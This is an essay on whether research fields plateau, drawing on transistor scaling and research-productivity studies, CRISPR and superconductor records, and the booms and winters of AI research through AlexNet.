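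Manufacturers name each generation of their process after a length, such as 3 or 2 nanometres, but no part of the transistor has that size, so gains in density are more informative. By TSMC's figures, its 7-nanometre process fits three times as many logic transistors into the same area as its 16-nanometre one, or about 1.7 times per generation, since there was a 10-nanometre process in between. The gain was 1.6 times from 5 to 3 nanometres, and is about 1.2 times from 3 nanometres to N2P, the version of its 2-nanometre process that TSMC expects most customers to use. Its next process, A16, should be ready for production in 2026 and add at most 10 percent. Whole chips gain less, because memory and analogue circuits shrink less than logic. TrendForce, a market research firm, puts the gain from 3 to 2 nanometres at about 15 percent for a mixed design.

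Speed is improving at a similar pace. N2P runs about 18 percent faster than the 3-nanometre process, or uses about 36 percent less power.

Cost is harder to establish because chipmakers don't publish their prices. The website Live in the Future combined estimates of density with press and industry estimates of the price of a wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips.

| Process | Start of production | Millions of transistors per mm² | Cost per billion transistors |
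|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | 2.5 | $11.30 |
| 28 nm | 2011 | 15.3 | $2.77 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 91.2 | $1.55 |
| 3 nm | 2022 | 291.8 | $0.97 |
| 2 nm | 2025 | 358.5 | $1.18 |

These figures are rough and assume that every part of the wafer works. If they are about right, transistors became more expensive in 2025 for the first time in at least two decades. Density doubled about every 2.7 years from 2004 to 2018 and every 3.5 years from 2018 to 2025.

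The industry is also developing stacked transistors, in which one half of a CMOS pair sits on top of the other. The Belgian research centre imec expects them to become viable at the 0.7-nanometre generation (Shilov, 2026, *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*). Transistors made from materials a few atoms thick are further off. Imec, TSMC and the machine maker ASML have built them using standard factory equipment, and 94 percent of them worked (James, 2026, *Post-silicon era gets closer*). That is impressive for a new material but far too low for a product, because if each transistor has a 94 percent chance of working, a circuit that needs 100 of them works about 0.2 percent of the time.

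### How many researchers it took

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known study of the research effort behind this progress. It measures progress as percentage growth and assumes a constant rate for chips of 35 percent a year (continuously compounded), equivalent to doubling every two years.

Companies rarely publish how many people work on transistors, so the team estimated research effort from spending. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the average income of American men with a college degree, which gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell to one eighteenth, halving about every ten years.

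Their 2017 working paper applies the same method to other fields:

| What research improved | Period | Rise in effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | Fell 18-fold |
| US corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | Fell 52-fold |
| US cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | Rose 1.7-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | Fell 5-fold |
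| Breast cancer survival | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | Fell 23-fold |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | Fell 41-fold |

The results also depend on what is counted. The cotton row includes research on pests and weeds, while the corn row covers only seed research. With pests and weeds included, research productivity in corn fell 12-fold. For breast cancer, effort is measured by the number of publications on clinical trials, which may have grown partly because researchers publish more readily. Productivity in cancer research rose until the mid-1980s before it fell. A later study by Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund, described on the blog Nintil, used the same approach and found similar declines in Germany and China.

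It would be easy to conclude that chips are among the fields closest to exhaustion, but Bloom and colleagues found the opposite. They calculated how much harder research becomes for each improvement already made, a quantity they call β (beta):

β = rate at which research productivity falls / growth rate of the technology

Research productivity in chips fell 6.8 percent a year while transistor counts grew 35 percent a year. The ratio of these rates, β, is about 0.2 for chips, compared with 3.4 for the US economy and 7.2 for corn. This means each doubling of the transistor count raises the effort needed for the next doubling by only about 15 percent. Productivity still fell quickly because the industry went through more than twenty doublings, and it could afford the research because demand for better chips kept growing. In the idea production function, φ equals 1 − β, or 0.8 for chips, which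 means that past advances made new ones easier to find, though not by enough for a constant number of researchers to keep up the pace.

### Objections to the estimate

The 18-fold figure depends on whose research we count. When Bloom and colleagues counted each firm's spending in proportion to the share of its patents that were for semiconductors, effort rose 8-fold. When they counted Intel alone, it rose 347-fold, but this mostly reflects the growth of a company that was three years old in 1971 and did 0.4 percent of the field's research. Missing records from the early years would exaggerate the rise, so they took care to include companies that have since disappeared. The 18-fold figure also assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so that λ in the idea production function is 0.75, effective effort rose only about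 9-fold. The 8-fold and 9-fold estimates still imply that research productivity fell, though by less.

A deeper objection is to measuring progress as percentage growth. A comment on the website Equitable Growth called it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case, since a recent doubling adds tens of millions of times as much density as one in the early 1970s. Measured in transistors added, output per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues concede the point in part, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Percentages are probably the better unit for forecasting chips, because users tend to notice whether a computer is twice as powerful, not how many transistors it gained.

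### Are ideas harder to find, or growth?

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026, first circulated in 2025) object to using growth to measure ideas, because growth can slow for other reasons, such as regulation or weaker competition. They used patents to represent ideas and a database of all US private employers to ask two separate questions: whether research spending still produces patents, and whether patents are still associated with growth.

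Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose by about half between the late 1970s and the 2010s. A firm that raised its research spending by 10 percent got about 2.5 percent more patents at the start of the period and nearly 5 percent more by the end. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–1982 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–2017. But the growth that firms achieved regardless of their patents declined after the early 2000s. Fort and colleagues suggest that ideas may now spread less easily from one firm to another.

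Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms may patent more readily than they used to. The steady link between patents and sales is somewhat reassuring. But one of the study's tests supports the other side, because the average number of patents per firm fell over time after adjusting for research spending.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Fort and colleagues count the flow of new patents, while Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth. A firm with 100 patents needs 10 new ones to increase its stock by 10 percent, but once it has 1,000, it needs 100. Researchers can therefore produce as many ideas per dollar as before, even though steady percentage growth requires more and more ideas. Fort and colleagues also accept that ideas level off within a technology as it matures, which was the original claim about chips.

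The disagreement matters more for the whole economy. If Bloom and colleagues are right, adding researchers, human or artificial, should speed up growth. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that if the obstacle is the spread of ideas, more researchers may not help much.

### Do technologies follow successive S-curves?

Chips are often used to illustrate the idea that a field progresses through a series of S-curves, each taking over as the last one flattens. In 2005 the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested this idea on 14 technologies in four markets. Few followed a single S-curve. Most improved in irregular steps, with long periods of no improvement followed by a sharp jump. Rival technologies could also overtake each other more than once.

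In one of their examples, gas-discharge lamps stopped improving for almost 20 years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which got better every few years. Then a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again. Anyone who had fitted an S-curve to the first few decades of gas discharge would have concluded that it had reached its limit.

Some of these steps come from the way we measure performance. If we plot the best product on the market, the line stays flat until a company releases a better one, even if its engineers make progress every month. This can explain flat stretches of two or three years, but is unlikely to explain one of twenty. Chips also improve in steps, one for each generation of manufacturing, but the steps have come so often and regularly that the long-run line looks smooth. Evidence from these other technologies suggests that such regularity is unusual, and it would be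 a mistake to expect it elsewhere.

### If effort stops growing

The transistor count grew steadily from 1971 to 2014 because research effort grew about 7 percent a year and offset the fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of what would happen if effort stayed constant from some point on. Growth would be proportional to

research effort / (transistor count)^β

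With β at about 0.2, the time needed to double the count would lengthen by about seven weeks every year.

| Years after effort stops growing | Time to double | Growth in count so far | Growth if effort had kept rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 years | | |
| 10 | 3.4 years | 14-fold | 32-fold |
| 20 | 4.7 years | 80-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 30 | 6.1 years | 290-fold | 32,768-fold |

Progress would continue, but after 20 years chips would have less than a tenth of the transistors they would otherwise have had. The result doesn't depend much on the estimate of research effort. The doubling time after 20 years would be 3.9 years if effort rose 8-fold instead of 18-fold, and 5.0 years if it rose 26-fold, as in the team's broadest count of research.

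Density has recently grown more slowly than this. It rose an estimated 23 percent between 2022 and 2025, even though TSMC has kept raising its research budget, and at that rate it would double about every ten years. One generation is little evidence, but the model has no term for a physical barrier, which could slow progress well before companies run out of money for research.

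## What do CRISPR and high-temperature superconductors show?

Chips improved in planned steps, but high-temperature superconductivity and CRISPR gene editing each advanced very quickly for seven years after a single surprising result, in 1986 and 2012 respectively. After that, the record temperature for superconductivity at normal pressure did not rise for more than three decades, while hospitals began using gene editing.

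### Cutting DNA at a chosen place

CRISPR is part of a bacterial immune system. Bacteria store snippets of DNA from viruses that have attacked them. When the same virus returns, the bacteria copy the snippets into RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, and proteins use the copies to find and cut the matching viral DNA. In 2012 a team led by Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna worked out how one of these proteins, Cas9, uses a pair of RNA molecules to cut both strands of DNA. The team then joined the two RNAs into one and showed that changing its sequence changed where Cas9 cut.

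The part of the guide that matches the DNA is usually 20 letters long, which allows about 1.1 trillion sequences. The human genome has about 6 billion places to match, counting both strands, so a random guide has only about a 0.5 percent chance of also matching somewhere else. Near matches are more common and can cause unwanted cuts. The target must also sit next to two Gs, which happens about once every eight letters.

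Biologists could already cut chosen genes with zinc finger nucleases (1996) and TALENs (2009). Both find their target through the protein, so researchers had to engineer a new protein for each target. According to *DNA-guided genome editing using structure-guided endonucleases*, this is why few laboratories adopted them. With Cas9, the protein stays the same and a researcher only has to order a new piece of RNA. By early 2013, other groups had used it to edit human cells.

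### Base editing and prime editing

After Cas9 cuts the DNA, the cell often rejoins the ends with a few letters missing or added. This works well for disabling a gene but poorly for correcting one. Researchers can supply a correct copy for the cell to work from, but Andrew Anzalone, who helped invent prime editing, told CRISPR Medicine News that this is generally inefficient and that most of the results usually contain unwanted changes.

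In 2016 David Liu's group at Harvard altered Cas9 to cut only one strand and attached an enzyme that changes the letter C so the cell reads it as T. A year later the group built a second editor that changes A to G. Since each edit also changes the opposite strand, the two base editors cover four of the twelve possible single-letter changes. They can't make the other eight changes or insert missing letters, and they sometimes alter neighbouring letters, as *Therapy Development by Genome Editing of Hematopoietic Stem Cells* explains.

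In 2019, the same group dealt with most of these limits by developing prime editing (Anzalone, Randolph and colleagues, *Search-and-replace genome editing without double-strand breaks or donor DNA*). Prime editing combines a Cas9 that cuts only one DNA strand with a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The guide RNA is extended to include the corrected sequence, which the enzyme copies directly into the cut strand.

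| Method | First reported | What it can do | First patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cas9 | 2012 | Cut both strands | 2016 |
| Base editing | 2016 | 4 of the 12 single-letter changes | 2022 |
| Prime editing | 2019 | All 12, plus short insertions and deletions | 2025 |

Both newer methods rely on the 2012 discovery to find their target. Biologists had known about the enzymes these methods add for much longer, in the case of reverse transcriptase since 1970. This fits Weitzman's account of recombination, because Cas9 made these older discoveries more useful.

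It also makes the breakthroughs hard to count. If base and prime editing are separate breakthroughs, the field has had three in 14 years, and a Poisson process at that rate gives a 66 percent chance of another within five years. If they are improvements to Cas9, the field has had one, and the chance is 30 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because we started counting in a year we knew contained a breakthrough.

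Researchers still use the old methods alongside the new ones. CRISPR Medicine News' *CMN Clinical Trials Global Report 2026 Sample* (2026) covers 149 gene-editing trials. Standard Cas9 accounts for 76 trials and base editing for 26, while TALENs and zinc finger nucleases account for 5 or 6 percent each. Trials take years to prepare, so these shares partly reflect what researchers preferred several years ago.

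### Papers, trials and treatments

Iyer, Tenchov and colleagues (2025), in *CRISPR Technology*, counted over 39,000 journal articles and 14,000 patents on CRISPR in medicine up to June 2024, and put average growth at 54 percent a year from 2014 to 2023. An average like this can hide a recent slowdown. For example, growth of 200, 150, 100, 50, 30 and 10 percent, followed by four years of no growth, also averages 54 percent. *Knowledge mapping and current trends of global research on CRISPR* reports a slight fall in cancer research papers involving CRISPR in 2021–2022, which hints at such a slowdown in that field.

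A narrower count shows growth continuing for longer. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The evolving landscape of gene editing therapies for human genetic diseases*, found 1,571 papers from 2005 to 2025, with the number doubling about every 2.5 years. The last six years account for 77 percent of them. Any field that doubles at that rate will have published about 81 percent of its papers in the last six years, so the 77 percent share doesn't indicate a recent surge.

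The first CRISPR trial began in 2016. By January 2026, CRISPR Medicine News had identified about 300 gene-editing trials, including those that use older methods. British regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, Casgevy, from Vertex and CRISPR Therapeutics, in November 2023 for two inherited blood disorders, sickle cell disease and beta thalassaemia. American regulators approved it for sickle cell disease that December. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, use Cas9 to disable a stretch of DNA that keeps fetal haemoglobin switched off, and return the cells. The 2012 method was good enough for this treatment because it only has to disable DNA.

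In 2025, KJ Muldoon, an infant with a life-threatening metabolic disorder, became the first person to receive a CRISPR therapy designed for one patient, after a six-month effort by scientists (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His doctors used base editing to correct his mutation (AZoLifeSciences, *CRISPR for Christmas*, 2025). Treating another child with a different mutation might require little more than a new guide RNA. In *Personalized CRISPR therapies could soon reach thousands*, Urnov and Kassim (2026) suggest that regulators let developers test similar treatments together instead of treating each as a new medicine.

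### A fall in investment

Meanwhile, investors were pulling back. Venture funding for gene therapy and gene editing companies fell from $8.2 billion in 2021 to $3.5 billion in 2023 and less than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to The News International's *Investors shift focus from gene therapy to lucrative weight-loss drugs*. In October 2026 Caribou Biosciences, which Doudna co-founded, stopped its research because it couldn't raise money, although one of its cancer therapies was ready for the last stage of trials (Jensen 2026, *Caribou to halt CAR-T work, lay off staff amid 'challenging' funding climate*).

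Some of the fall has little to do with gene editing. S&P Global (2026) found that the number of venture funding rounds for US biotechnology companies of all kinds had fallen 25 percent in a year. There are also signs of a recovery. In August, *Scribe's Benjamin Oakes on a rare IPO* (Wu, 2026) reported the first stock market listing by a gene editing company in more than two years.

Cell and gene therapy deals totaled $16.6 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $12.0 billion in all of 2025, but about $13.9 billion of the 2026 total was acquisitions. That money goes to shareholders, not directly to new research, and ISCT's *Tracking Investment in CGT* (2026) found no clear evidence that investment had risen.

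Discovery didn't fall when funding did. Between 2021 and 2026, researchers published more papers on gene editing therapies, treated the first patient with prime editing and kept inventing tools. CRISPR Medicine News' *CMN Weekly (24 Juli 2026)* described one such tool, a redesigned enzyme that inserts long DNA sequences at chosen places, with up to 29 percent efficiency in human immune cells.

The likely reason is that venture capital mostly pays to turn a method into a product, while base and prime editing came from a university laboratory. But a funding cut can reduce discovery later, and it has already narrowed what companies try. The Innovative Genomics Institute (2024) found that CRISPR companies had cut staff and focused on their most advanced products, and that trials had reached only one new disease area that year.

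### The superconductor records

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, but only below its critical temperature. Physicists measure this temperature in kelvins (K) above absolute zero, −273 °C. The first known superconductor, identified in 1911, was mercury, with a critical temperature of 4.2 K. By 1974 the record had risen only to 23.2 K, in a compound of niobium and germanium.

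In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found signs of superconductivity at about 35 K in a ceramic made of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen. Most physicists had been searching among metals, and ceramics usually conduct electricity badly. Other groups could make copper oxides in an ordinary furnace, so thousands of researchers joined in. Paul Chu's group found that squeezing the ceramic raised its critical temperature. Physicists then got a similar effect by replacing lanthanum with yttrium, whose atoms are smaller, and reached 93 K in 1987. At that temperature the material could be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which is cheap and boils at 77 K.

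| Year | Material | Critical temperature | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Niobium–germanium | 23 K | Normal |
| 1986 | Lanthanum–barium copper oxide | about 35 K | Normal |
| 1987 | Yttrium–barium copper oxide | 93 K | Normal |
| 1993 | Mercury-based copper oxide | 133 K | Normal |
| 1994 | The same mercury compound | 164 K | 31 gigapascals |
| 2019 | Lanthanum hydride | 260 K | 190 gigapascals |
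| 2026 | The mercury compound, after rapid release of pressure | 151 K | Normal |

The record critical temperature at normal pressure rose by 110 K between 1986 and 1993, then did not rise again until 2026. *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026) reports the new record, set with the same material as the old one. Deng and colleagues squeezed a crystal about a tenth of a millimetre across to 18.9 gigapascals, roughly 190,000 times atmospheric pressure, which raised its critical temperature to 158 K. They then cooled it to 4.2 K and released the pressure suddenly. The crystal kept most of the gain, probably because the process left strain or defects in its structure.

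The gain fades as the crystal warms. One sample's transition temperature dropped from 147 K to 143 K after time at room temperature, and was only about 140 K after the team removed it from the press. Another sample showed a possible transition at 172 K, but the team couldn't reproduce it. The record is real, but the material isn't yet practical for cables, which would have to survive storage at room temperature.

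### Hydrides, nickelates and a missing theory

Hydrides, compounds rich in hydrogen, hold the high-pressure records. Physicists looked for them because of the standard theory of superconductivity, published in 1957, in which vibrations in the surrounding atoms help electrons form pairs. Light atoms vibrate faster, which tends to raise the critical temperature, and hydrogen is the lightest. Calculations published in 2017 predicted that lanthanum hydride would superconduct at very high temperatures, and experimenters then confirmed it. The pressure of 190 gigapascals is more than half that at the centre of the Earth, so hydrides have no practical use yet. *Nature* also retracted two papers that claimed room-temperature superconductivity in hydrides, one in 2022 and one in 2023.

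Nickelates, which contain nickel instead of copper, became the third family of high-temperature superconductors, after the copper oxides and a group of iron compounds discovered in 2008. In 2023 physicists found superconductivity at about 80 K in a nickelate under high pressure. A team in China has since raised this to 100.5 K by replacing lanthanum with neodymium, whose atoms are smaller, much as others had done with yttrium in 1987 (Zhu 2026, *镍氧化物超导转变温度突破100 K*). The team found that the critical temperature rises as the spacing between the crystal's layers shrinks. The nickelates' critical temperatures are still below those of the best copper oxides, but physicists can now compare the two families.

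So the field plateaued on one measure, but it kept finding new families of materials. Companies also learned to make the 1987 compound into long tapes for powerful magnets, including those for experimental fusion reactors.

Physicists still have no accepted theory of superconductivity in the copper oxides, and most think that vibrations alone can't explain it. In October 2026 they were still debating the pseudogap, a partial loss of the energies available to electrons that appears above the critical temperature. Some had thought that the pseudogap was an early stage of superconductivity, but *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors* (McRae, 2026) describes new evidence suggesting that the two compete. Without a theory, researchers can't calculate which untested copper oxide would have a higher critical temperature, or whether 133 K is close to the limit for such materials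 at normal pressure.

### Why the famous cases mislead

These histories, like the laser's recovery, are well known partly because they turned out well or at least promised a great deal. This creates selection bias, because the outcome affects which cases people study. Suppose 100 fields stall and 30 recover. If writers remember 80 percent of the fields that recovered but only 10 percent of those that did not, we will read about 24 recoveries and 7 failures, and the recovery rate will look like 77 percent instead of 30 percent.

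The bias also affects which discoveries we call breakthroughs. We call Cas9 a breakthrough because many people built on it, so a list of breakthroughs is bound to show a burst of activity after each one. Zinc finger nucleases did a similar job 16 years earlier but had much less effect, so few people would list them.

Whether RNA interference seems to have plateaued depends on when it is judged. In 1998 Andrew Fire and Craig Mello reported that double-stranded RNA could silence a matching gene in worms. Drug companies invested heavily but struggled to get the RNA into human cells before the body destroyed it. Roche abandoned the field in 2010, and in 2014 Merck agreed to sell Sirna, which it had bought for $1.1 billion, for about $175 million. Meanwhile, researchers learned to deliver RNA to the liver, first inside tiny fat particles and later by attaching a sugar that liver cells absorb.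 Regulators approved the first drug in 2018, and investors returned. City Therapeutics, which works on RNA interference, raised $99.5 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to ISCT.

An observer in 2011 could have cited RNA interference as a stalled field, but it had recovered by 2026. Gene editing also has trouble reaching tissues beyond the blood and the liver. The recovery of RNA interference is weak evidence that gene editing will follow the same path, because we picked this precedent knowing how it turned out. A fairer test would follow every field on a list drawn up before the outcomes were known, such as all the research programmes that one agency funded in 1990.

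### What separates the cases?

Three features might explain why some of these fields kept moving.

| Field | Reusable, programmable tool | Working theory | Cheap experiments | What stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene editing | Yes | Yes | Yes, in cells | Venture funding, after 2021 |
| RNA interference | Yes | Yes | Yes, in cells | Industry support, around 2010 |
| Copper oxides | No | No | Yes | Normal-pressure record, 1993–2026 |
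| Hydrides | No | Yes | No | Use at normal pressure |

A programmable tool helps because an improvement carries over to every target. When Liu's group built a better editor, other researchers could use it on thousands of genes by changing the guide. An improved copper oxide is only one material, and the recipe for the next may be different. RNA interference was just as easy to program, though, and companies still abandoned it because they couldn't deliver the drug.

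Cheap experiments probably explain why the record transition temperature of the copper oxides rose so quickly in the first seven years, when any well-equipped laboratory could try new mixtures. The record then stopped rising even though the experiments were still cheap, so low cost clearly wasn't enough to sustain progress.

A working theory looks like the best candidate for what keeps a field from plateauing, because it led physicists to the hydride superconductors despite very difficult experiments. However, laser physicists understood why short pulses damaged their amplifiers, and laser intensity still stalled for about 15 years.

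The number of cases is also far too small. Suppose we compare two fields that stalled with two that didn't, and that a feature unrelated to stalling is present in half of all fields. The chance that both successful fields have it and both stalled fields lack it is 1 in 16. With ten such independent features, the chance that at least one fits this pattern is 48 percent.

Gene editing is also still young. Prime editing arrived seven years after Cas9, and the copper oxides reached 133 K seven years after the 1986 discovery. In 1993 nobody could have known that this record would last until 2026. Researchers have invented other gene-editing tools since 2019, but prime editing took six years to reach a patient, so we may not know until the 2030s whether any of them is as important as prime editing.

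## What ended the earlier waves of AI research?

Artificial intelligence is a useful case because historians have written about its failures as well as its successes. They usually describe the field as a series of booms separated by "AI winters", when funding and interest fell. Two approaches competed for most of this history. Symbolic AI reasons with explicit rules that people write, while connectionist AI uses neural networks, which learn numerical weights from examples.

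### Perceptrons

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the Mark I Perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise images. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the machine's crude 400-pixel camera, which was connected to 512 adjustable weights that drove eight outputs.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in a 1969 book how little a single layer of weights could do. Suppose an output should switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on. A perceptron multiplies each input (0 or 1) by its weight, adds the results and switches on if the sum is above a threshold θ. The weights must therefore satisfy

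w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ, 0 ≤ θ and w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

The first two conditions make w₁ + w₂ larger than 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, w₁ + w₂ is also larger than θ, which contradicts the last condition. Training cannot fix this. An extra layer between input and output can, but no method for training one was widely known until 1986.

Most computer scientists dropped neural networks for those 17 years, and a leading textbook of 1983 dismissed them in two sentences. Work continued in engineering and psychology departments, often under the name "pattern recognition".

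### Symbolic AI and the 1970s

Symbolic AI began with a theorem prover that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw wrote in the 1950s. Programs like this search through possible steps for a sequence that reaches the goal. In 1960 Simon predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to do any job in an organisation.

Search becomes impractical as solutions get longer. With ten options at each step, a five-step solution is one of 100,000 sequences, and a twenty-step solution is one of 10²⁰. Researchers coped by working on smaller problems. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU (1971) could discuss toy blocks on a simulated table in fluent English, but Winograd later admitted that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue.

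Machine translation lost its funding first. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee sponsored by the US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, published a damning review. ALPAC (1966) still considered $2.5 to $3 million a year reasonable for research on language and computers. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, wrote that the review nevertheless ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years, but in a later history, *Machine Translation*, he put the gap at about a decade.

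In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a critical survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, wrote in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the survey was meant to help the council decide on requests for funding. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, says the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. Britain then ended support for AI at most of its universities.

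Congress had its own reasons for the American cuts, which are often blamed on Lighthill too. That same year, it barred the defence research agency ARPA from funding work without direct military relevance, out of concern about military influence over universities. ARPA had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford.

The idea of a first AI winter from 1974 to 1980 rests on these cuts. Yet SIGART, the main American society for AI researchers, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, or 23 percent a year, compared with roughly 19 percent a year over the previous four years. Membership is a loose measure of the field's size, since anyone interested could join. Still, funding seems to have fallen at a few famous laboratories while the rest of the field grew, and people from those laboratories wrote most of the memoirs.

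### Expert systems

By the 1970s, researchers had concluded that programs needed knowledge more than clever reasoning. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built Dendral, which worked out the structure of chemicals, and Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections. An engineer interviewed specialists, wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules and corrected the rules when the program made mistakes. The group then removed Mycin's medical rules so that others could add their own rules to the remaining "shell".

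The best-known commercial system was XCON, which turned customers' orders for DEC computers into lists of parts. It started with 480 rules, and DEC said that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Companies and governments rushed to invest. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts commercial investment at about $1 billion in 1985 alone. Japan had started a large national computing project, and in 1983 the US defence agency, by then called DARPA, responded with its Strategic Computing Initiative.

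Expert systems failed on anything slightly outside their rules, and they couldn't learn, so people had to keep the rules up to date. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff for this work, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. At an assumed $150,000 each, they would have cost about $9 million a year, well below the savings DEC claimed. Few other companies had enough suitable work to justify such a team. Cheaper general-purpose machines also replaced the special computers on which many of the systems ran.

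DARPA gave up its flagship project, a self-driving vehicle, at the end of 1987. Drew McDermott of Yale had described this collapse as a worst case at a 1984 conference panel, including the failed vehicles and the researchers renaming their projects.

Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell to a low around 1999, and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. This was the deepest lull in the field's history, but much of the technology survived. Companies kept using if-then rules under the name "business logic", and database software added them as a feature. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

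### The neural network revival

Conference attendance peaked in 1986, the year David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* on backpropagation, the method that made it practical to train networks with several layers. Others had worked out versions of the method earlier.

Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works backwards. Suppose a small increase in the output would cut the error by 3 times the size of the increase, and a hidden unit feeds the output through a weight of 0.5. A small increase in the hidden unit would then cut the error by 1.5 times the size of that increase. The program repeats this calculation for each earlier layer and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

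At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun and colleagues used the method to read handwritten digits. Their convolutional networks slide one small set of weights across the whole image, so what the network learns about a pen stroke in one corner applies everywhere. By 1996 commercial cheque-reading machines were using the technology.

But the signal that backpropagation sends backwards can fade. If each layer halves it, only 0.1 percent is left after ten layers, and the early layers barely learn. The problem is severe in networks that read text step by step, because every step acts as another layer. The LSTM largely avoids it because its memory carries the signal back over many steps almost undiminished. The design dates from 1997, two years before conference attendance reached its low.

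Neural networks also needed more training data and computing power than most researchers had. On the small datasets of the time, simpler statistical methods often did as well with much less computation. Neural networks remained a minor part of computer science until the 2010s, about 17 years after the revival faded.

### Statistical learning

The statistical methods had started in the 1970s, when a group at IBM led by Fred Jelinek worked on speech recognition without trying to make the computer understand language. Their program scored each candidate word by how well it matched the sound and how likely it was to follow the words before it. To estimate that likelihood, the group needed a huge amount of text, and they found much of it in 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while fighting antitrust cases.

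By 1984 the system could transcribe sentences from a 5,000-word vocabulary, though each sentence took a mainframe all night. IBM successfully applied the same approach to machine translation in the late 1980s. By about 1992 statistical methods were mainstream in language processing, and by the end of the decade home computers could take dictation. In a 1988 book, Judea Pearl gave AI a way to reason with probabilities instead of certainties, using what he called Bayesian networks.

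This wave grew throughout the slump in expert systems and never had an AI winter of its own. It ended in the 2010s because neural networks did the same tasks better.

### AlexNet

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network now known as AlexNet in a contest to label photographs. The contest used 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories from the ImageNet collection. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the second-place team.

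AlexNet was a convolutional network trained by backpropagation. A French vision researcher, interviewed for *La revanche des neurones* (2018), recalled that when someone asked LeCun whether it differed fundamentally from the models he had invented in the 1980s, LeCun replied that they were exactly the same. That exaggerates a little, since AlexNet had some newer training tricks and about 60 million parameters, roughly a thousand times as many as LeCun's best-known digit reader. But the main idea had been public for over twenty years. Researchers had lacked a large labelled dataset and the fast, cheap chips that the video game industry later developed.

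### Who adapted

Bao and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, write that most machine-learning researchers, including AlexNet's creators, did not anticipate the shift to deep learning. Bao and Li identified 5,359 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the field's two leading conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers at those conferences until 2022.

For each year, one study scored how closely each researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones, from 0 to 100. It then ranked the papers by citations against others from the same conference and year. Before 2013, sticking to old topics made no difference to this rank. Afterwards, each extra 10 points of similarity was associated with a rank about 1.8 percentile points lower. Researchers who kept to their old topics published slightly more, about 0.3 extra papers a year for each extra 10 points.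 Impact rose most for people whose new work overlapped with their old work by 25 to 50 percent, so changing topics completely was not the best strategy.

The estimated penalty is fairly small, but it may be an underestimate. The citation analysis covers only 2,739 of the researchers because it requires papers in more than one year, so it leaves out anyone whose work the conferences stopped accepting.

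Bao and Li also conclude that successful researchers adapted more slowly, but this holds mainly for those who published a lot. Each extra paper in one year was associated with 3.2 more points of similarity the next year, while citations had almost no effect. The method may explain part of the link, since two large samples of text tend to look more alike than two small ones, whoever wrote them.

They also found that high impact in one year predicts lower impact in the next, but this is weak evidence that influence passed from some researchers to others. The model compares each researcher with their own average, and an unusually good year is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one even when nothing has changed in the field.

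### Is there a cycle?

| Wave | Founding result | What slowed it | Lull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons | Late 1950s | Single layer of weights | 1969–1986 |
| Early symbolic AI | 1950s | Explosive search, funding rules | 1974–1980, at a few laboratories |
| Expert systems | Late 1960s | Upkeep, brittleness, broken promises | 1986 to early 2010s |
| Neural network revival | 1986 | Too little data and computing power | Mid-1990s to 2012 |
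| Statistical learning | 1970s | Overtaken by deep learning | None |
| Deep learning | 2012 | | |

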